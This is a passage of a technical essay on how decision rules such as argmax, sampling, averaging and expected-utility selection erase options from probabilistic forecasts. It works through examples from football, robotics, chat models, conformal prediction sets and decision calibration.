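In all seven cases, someone turned a forecast into a single choice and lost something, but the causes differ. The decision rule removes football draws from the predictions, though the probabilities still include them. A chat model no longer produces some jokes because training nearly removed them from its probabilities. Minority answers disappear from a simulated poll largely because the researcher asks each imaginary person for one answer.

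The last four columns of the table show whether each remedy brings back what is missing.

| Case | What goes missing | Main cause | Sampling | Mean or median | Expected utility | Full distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football results | Draws | Decision rule | Yes | Median, in close matches | If near misses cost less, or the odds are good | Yes |
| Grades | Middle grades, rare classes | Decision rule, or a model that can't tell grades apart | Yes | Usually | If the penalties favour them | Yes |
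| Declining to answer | "I don't know" | Decision rule, and training that rewards guesses | No | No | Yes, once declining has a value | Only if the user acts on it |
| Text generation | Normal length and variety | Search for the most probable text | Yes, with some errors | No | Quality but not variety | Too many texts to list |
| Chat models | Other good answers | Training | No | No | No | Partly |
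| Simulated surveys | Minority answers | Question asked, and training | If the model can sample | No | No | Yes, for totals |
| Agents | Hedges, questions | Decision rule | No | Rarely | Yes, if it compares whole plans | Not by itself |

For text, the expected-utility method is minimum Bayes risk decoding. For chat models, "partly" refers to asking for several answers at once, as in Verbalized Sampling.

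One way to find the cause is to add up the model's probabilities over many cases and compare the totals with what happened. If the totals match the outcomes but the counts of picks don't, the decision rule is responsible. If the probabilities leave the option out, the model is at fault, and a different decision rule won't fix it. If asking for percentages instead of a single pick changes the result, the question is part of the problem. Comparing totals doesn't work for hedging actions or abstention, because they have no probability to add up.

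### What sampling costs

Sampling names outcome $i$ with probability $p_i$, and is then right with probability $p_i$, so its expected accuracy is the sum of the squared probabilities. For 0.45, 0.26 and 0.29, that is 35.4%, against 45% for the argmax decision. If the most probable outcome has probability $p$, the loss of accuracy is

$$p - \sum_i p_i^2 \;\le\; p - p^2 \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{4},$$

so sampling never costs more than 25 percentage points. The cost is highest when a favourite with a probability of about one half faces many unlikely rivals. It is zero when all the options are equally likely.

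Someone who can see all the cases together can restore the base rates more cheaply. Suppose that the 100 cases are of two kinds. In 50 of them, low, middle and high have probabilities of 0.60, 0.26 and 0.14, and in the other 50 they have probabilities of 0.30, 0.26 and 0.44. The overall rates are still 45, 26 and 29 in 100. One could name each outcome exactly that many times, placing the names where they are most likely to be right:

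| Method | Low / middle / high named | Expected number right |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable outcome | 50 / 0 / 50 | 52.0 |
| Fixed quotas | 45 / 26 / 29 | 46.5 |
| Sampling | 45 / 26 / 29 on average | 39.9 |

The quotas reduce accuracy less than half as much as sampling does, but they distort the pattern within each kind of case. They place 21 of the 26 "middle" labels in the second kind, although about 13 middle outcomes occur in each kind. Sampling reproduces the rates both within each kind and overall, so it is the better choice for a simulated population whose subgroups researchers will compare.

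Sampling is harder to justify for a one-off decision. The expected value of a random choice is an average of the expected values of the actions it might pick, so it can't be higher than that of the best action. This argument assumes that the probabilities are right and that there is nothing to learn from trying alternatives. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) mentions a doctor who varies the advice given to similar patients because it is unclear which treatment policy is best, but this reason for variety comes from doubt about the probabilities themselves.

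### Who sets the costs, and how wrong they can be

When every error is equally bad, expected-utility selection chooses the most probable option, as argmax does. Any difference between the two methods comes from how bad someone has said each error is, so it matters who makes that judgment.

Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, describe a company that supplies the same skin-disease model to many hospitals. The hospitals have different treatments available, and how bad a given mistake is can change within one hospital when a new treatment arrives, so the company can't build in one weighting of mistakes that suits them all. It seems better for the developer to supply probabilities, and for the people who bear the consequences, or someone acting for them, to decide how bad each mistake would be.

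Estimates of how bad each error is often don't have to be precise. In the earlier biopsy example, where a missed cancer was 19 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, any ratio between 9 and 49 would select the same 200 patients.

The forecast of 0.45, 0.26 and 0.29 leaves less room for error. Suppose a near miss has a loss of 1 and a miss by two steps has a loss of $k$. The expected loss is $0.26 + 0.29k$ for "low" and 0.74 for "middle", so "middle" is better if $k$ is above about 1.66. Someone who assumes that $k$ is 2 when it is 1.5 chooses "middle", which raises the expected loss by 0.045 per case compared with the best choice. Someone who treats all errors as equal when $k$ is 3 chooses "low", which raises it by 0.39. A small mistake about the losses does little harm because it changes the choice only when the options are almost equally good, but a large mistake can do a lot.

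Stated costs can also remove an option altogether. Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, tested decision rules on Californian house values. The investor could choose an investment level $a$ of 0.6, 0.75 or 0.9, and the utility was

$$u(a, y) = 0.9\,a\,y - C(a),$$

where $y$ is the house value on a scale from 0 to 1 and $C(a)$ is 0.02, 0.05 or 0.20. Even for the most valuable houses ($y = 1$), the three levels are worth 0.52, 0.625 and 0.61. The highest level is therefore never the best, whatever the forecast. Lowering its cost from 0.20 to just under 0.185 would make it the best choice at the very top of the scale. Before relying on a set of costs, it is worth checking which actions they can ever select.

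### When the average hits the obstacle

Reporting a mean or median works when the middle is a reasonable compromise, but otherwise averaging can produce the worst option available. *Manipulate by Seeing* (2023) demonstrates this with a robot pushing a block to a target without disturbing an obstacle in the way. The researchers collected 100 demonstrations, half going left around the obstacle and half going right. A controller trained to copy them by minimizing squared error pushed the block straight ahead, towards the obstacle.

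Suppose an obstacle extends from −0.5 to 0.5, with gaps at −1 and 1. If a share $q$ of the demonstrations go left, their mean position is $1 - 2q$. The mean clears the obstacle only if more than 75% of the demonstrations use the same side. Squared loss counts the centre as a moderate error in either direction, even though going there causes a collision.

Argmax works well here because the most common route leads through a gap. Sampling also works, as long as the robot keeps to the route it sampled. Expected-utility selection avoids the centre too if the utility function gives collisions a very low value.

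Driving models face a similar choice at junctions. In *Diffusion-2BC*, Machado and Antonelo (2026) trained models that turn random noise into an action step by step, so different noise can lead to a left or a right turn. On a simpler test with several valid answers, their method had an error 85% lower than that of a model trained only on squared error, which favours the average answer. That average can be a poor action, but learning to predict it helps the model interpret images. They therefore kept squared error as an extra training signal and discarded the part of the model trained on it before use. The extra signal reduced the error by about 10% compared with the noise-based method alone.

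*Controlling Steering with Energy-Based Models* (2023) compared models on real roads, at three places where a side road might mislead them. The ordinary regression model swerved on 89% of passes, compared with 44% for a classification model and 33% for a model that can represent several separate steering angles. Each figure comes from only nine passes. The models that swerved less did not need fewer human interventions overall, probably because such places made up a small part of the route.

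In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) found that replacing a randomly drawn action with the mean of 64 draws did little harm on common robot tests. The success rate fell from 0.97 to 0.95 for pushing a T-shaped block, from 0.99 to 0.97 for kitchen tasks and from 0.80 to 0.76 for hanging a tool. Even where two routes were equally good, the trained models' actions formed a single cluster, so there were no separate routes to average. The result suggests that the problem is rarer in standard tests than researchers had assumed, though it doesn't make averaging safe where separate routes exist.

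*MARS Policy* (Jia, An and colleagues, 2026) limits randomness to the points where demonstrations diverge, such as a junction, and otherwise lets the robot act almost deterministically. In real-world tests, this improved the success rate by 16.67% and reduced computing delay by 83.20% compared with a method that starts from random noise throughout.

### What prediction sets leave to the user

A system can also return several options and leave the choice to the user. *Conformal prediction* produces a set of answers that contains the right one at least, say, 90% of the time. Hullman and colleagues describe the usual procedure, which needs a collection of cases with known answers that the model did not see in training:

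1. For each of these cases, calculate a score, such as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer.
2. Find the threshold that about 90% of the scores don't exceed.
3. For a new case, include every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

If $C(X)$ is the set for case $X$, the guarantee is

$$P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \ge 0.9.$$

It holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, as long as the new cases come from the same source as the known ones. A poor model produces larger sets.

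A prediction set can still leave out the middle. With the forecast of 0.45 for low, 0.26 for middle and 0.29 for high, the scores are 0.55, 0.74 and 0.71. If the user asks for 70% coverage, the set is "low or high", which is right about 74% of the time. The middle outcome enters only when the required coverage exceeds roughly 74%, and the set then contains all three outcomes without showing which is more likely.

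The guarantee is an average over cases, but Hullman and colleagues note that some researchers misread it as a promise about each individual. For example, a method that covers 95% of 900 easy cases and 45% of 100 hard ones has an overall coverage of exactly 90%, but a patient with a hard case can't rely on that figure.

The set also doesn't show which of its members are more likely, so the user needs some way to choose. Hullman and colleagues cite interviews in which clinicians described using sets to rule out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) proves that if the set is all the user knows, the best cautious policy is to choose the action whose worst result within the set is least bad.

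This policy can bring back a hedging action. In the earlier example with a hedge worth 7 in either state, it chooses the hedge whenever both states are in the set, even when the first state has a probability of 0.9 and action A has a higher expected value of 9. The required coverage then affects the choice much as a penalty would, and someone still has to set it.

*Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) derives the decision rule and the prediction sets together to minimize expected loss in the worst case that the coverage guarantee allows. That worst case includes outcomes outside the set, which users would ignore if they looked only at the outcomes in it.

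Reported probabilities give the user more information than the most probable option alone. If they are calibrated, no policy based on them does better than acting as if they were true. Gopalan and Hu prove the converse for yes-or-no outcomes, that forecasts must be calibrated if acting as if they were true is the best policy for every possible decision.

They also limit the damage from imperfect calibration. If payoffs range from 0 to 1, trusting the forecasts lowers the user's average payoff by at most twice the average calibration error. Suppose a model always gives an event a 50% chance and the true rate is 55%. A user who has to guess whether the event will happen sees no reason to prefer either answer and might always guess "no". That guess is right 45% of the time, while "yes" would be right 55% of the time, so a calibration error of 0.05 has lowered the average payoff by 0.10.

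The guarantee covers users who know nothing relevant beyond the forecast. Hullman and colleagues point out that a doctor who has examined the patient may know something the forecast doesn't reflect, and could do worse by following even a perfectly calibrated probability.

### Which probabilities have to be right

Full calibration is hard to check when there are many classes, but most uses of a forecast need less:

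| Use of the forecast | What has to be accurate |
|---|---|
| Name the most probable option | Which option ranks first |
| Match overall base rates, by sampling or adding up | Each option's average probability |
| Decline below a confidence threshold | The top answer's probability |
| Apply a cut-off to one class | That class's probability |
| Report the mean | The average outcome |
| Report the median | The chances of falling above and below each grade |
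| Return a prediction set | No probabilities, but the known cases must resemble the new ones |
| Maximize one stated utility | The expected utility of each action |
| Maximize any utility | The whole forecast |

Zhao and colleagues prove that calibration of the top answer is exactly what a user needs under the costs in Chow's rule for declining. Users with other costs get no such guarantee. The earlier model that gave 0.45, 0.15 and 0.40 when the true rates were 0.45, 0.26 and 0.29 would count as calibrated by this standard, because its top probability is correct. Suppose the middle figure were the probability of a draw in a football match, with odds of 5.00 on the draw. A bettor relying on the model would expect a one-dollar bet on the draw to lose 25 cents on average, when it actually gains 30 cents.

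*Decision calibration*, which Zhao and colleagues introduced, starts from the decisions that users will make. Let $\hat p(X)$ be the forecast, $\delta$ a rule that turns forecasts into actions, and $\ell$ the loss. If $\hat Y$ is an imaginary outcome drawn from the forecast and $Y$ is the real one, the condition is

$$E\big[\ell(\hat Y, \delta(\hat p(X)))\big] = E\big[\ell(Y, \delta(\hat p(X)))\big]$$

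for every loss in a chosen family and every decision rule that is best for some loss in that family. In words, the average loss that users calculate from the forecasts is the average loss they actually suffer. A user whose loss is in the family then has two assurances. The average loss is known in advance, and no rule designed for another loss in the family would do better.

This is easier to achieve than full calibration because the forecasts only need to be right on average within each group of cases that lead to the same action. The data needed for full calibration grows exponentially with the number of classes, but it grows much more slowly for decisions with a limited number of actions. Zhao and colleagues' method repeatedly finds the way of assigning forecasts to actions that has the largest average errors, then corrects those errors.

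One test of the method used photographs of skin lesions in seven categories. Before correction, a hospital choosing between treatment and no treatment would generally have suffered a much greater loss than the forecasts implied. After correction, the actual loss almost matched the forecast one. In wider tests with randomly generated losses, the decisions improved only slightly, so the main benefit was that the hospital would know how much loss to expect.

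A decision-calibrated model can still lead to avoidable losses. Suppose a missed disease counts as a loss of 4 and an unnecessary treatment as a loss of 1, so patients are treated when their forecast probability of disease is above 0.2. The model gives half the patients a probability of 0.3 and the other half 0.5, but the true rates are 0.1 and 0.7. Everyone is treated, because both forecasts are above the cut-off. The average forecast of 0.4 is correct, and so is the expected loss of 0.6 per patient. Treating only the patients with a forecast of 0.5 would reduce the loss to 0.35.

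Kiyani and colleagues prove that trusting the forecast is still the best policy in the worst case. For instance, a doctor who knows only that the model is decision calibrated can't rule out true rates of 0.5 and 0.3. With those rates, leaving the patients at 0.3 untreated would raise the loss from 0.6 to 1.35.

If the calibration is weaker than this, a more cautious rule can be better. Kiyani and colleagues show that when a model is right only on average within broad bands of its forecasts, a cautious user should act on the average for the band. They also tested a cautious rule for another weak form of calibration, on decisions about how much capacity a bicycle-sharing scheme should provide. The rule scored lower than trusting the forecast under normal conditions (0.463 against 0.474), but higher under conditions designed to hurt users who trust the forecast (0.412 against 0.393).

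In *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration*, Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2025) propose a way to test calibration for a particular utility function. The test groups cases by the utility the user expects and checks whether the average utility received in each group matches it. This remains practical with thousands of classes, but it shows only whether users can accurately predict the utility they will get, not whether they have chosen well.

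When Hegazy and colleagues compared ways of correcting an image classifier with 1,000 classes, the best method depended on the utility. Vector scaling was the best when the utility depended on how highly the model ranked the right answer, but the worst of the correction methods when it depended only on what the right answer was. A developer who doesn't know how users will use the probabilities can't be sure of choosing the right correction.

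*Hierarchical Utility Calibration for Structured Multiclass Decisions* (Futami, Huang and Takeuchi, 2026) shows how a model can pass the utility test because its errors cancel. Suppose a model gives patients a 50% chance of having an infection and predicts that treatment helps half of those infected, so it expects treatment to help 25% of all patients. In reality, 70% have the infection and treatment helps about 36% of them, which is also about 25% of all patients. The two errors shift the expected benefit by about 0.1 in opposite directions. The forecast is good enough for deciding whether to treat everyone, but a hospital that used it to plan isolation beds would have far too few. Futami and colleagues therefore test each step separately.

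All of these guarantees can also fail when the stakes vary from case to case. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, proves that the policy with the highest expected utility also yields the highest actual total if the predictions are right, on average, for each group of events with the same utility. Suppose a model gives 100 events a probability of 0.2 each, and half are worth 1 point if they happen and half are worth 100. Twenty happen, as predicted, so a calibration check that ignores the stakes would reveal no error. But only two of the twenty are valuable ones, so the actual total is 218 points instead of the expected 1,010.

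### The case for the most probable option

The best argument for choosing the most probable option is that it requires no utilities, so people who disagree about how bad each error is can still use the same rule. The rule is also simple to explain and repeatable, so two patients with the same forecast get the same answer, and an auditor can reproduce it.

Choosing the most probable option can also work with inaccurate probabilities. A model that is far too confident still chooses correctly if it ranks the right option first, whereas an expected-utility calculation may go wrong. Because this method always returns one of the listed options, it never produces a compromise that leads into an obstacle.

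It is the best policy when every error costs the same, and it is often the best policy when errors differ. Suppose that a right answer costs nothing and that the worst error costs at most $R$ times as much as the mildest. If the mildest costs 1, naming an option with probability $p$ has an expected loss of at most $R(1-p)$. Naming any other option has an expected loss of at least $p$. The most probable option is therefore certain to be the best one to name if

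$$p \ge \frac{R}{1+R}.$$

If the worst error is four times as bad as the mildest, a probability of 80% is enough to make the most probable option the best choice. If it is 19 times as bad, the probability has to be 95%. A system whose forecasts are usually above the relevant threshold would gain little from a more elaborate method. Below the threshold, the most probable option may still be the best choice, but checking this requires considering how bad each possible error would be.

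The claim that argmax needs no utilities is only partly true, because argmax treats all errors as equal whether or not anyone has decided that they are. That default is reasonable for a quiz question but poor for a cancer test. Using argmax also assumes that the only possible action is to name one of the outcomes. If a system can decline, ask a question or hedge, even a very probable answer may not be the best choice, as in the earlier example of the emailed contract.
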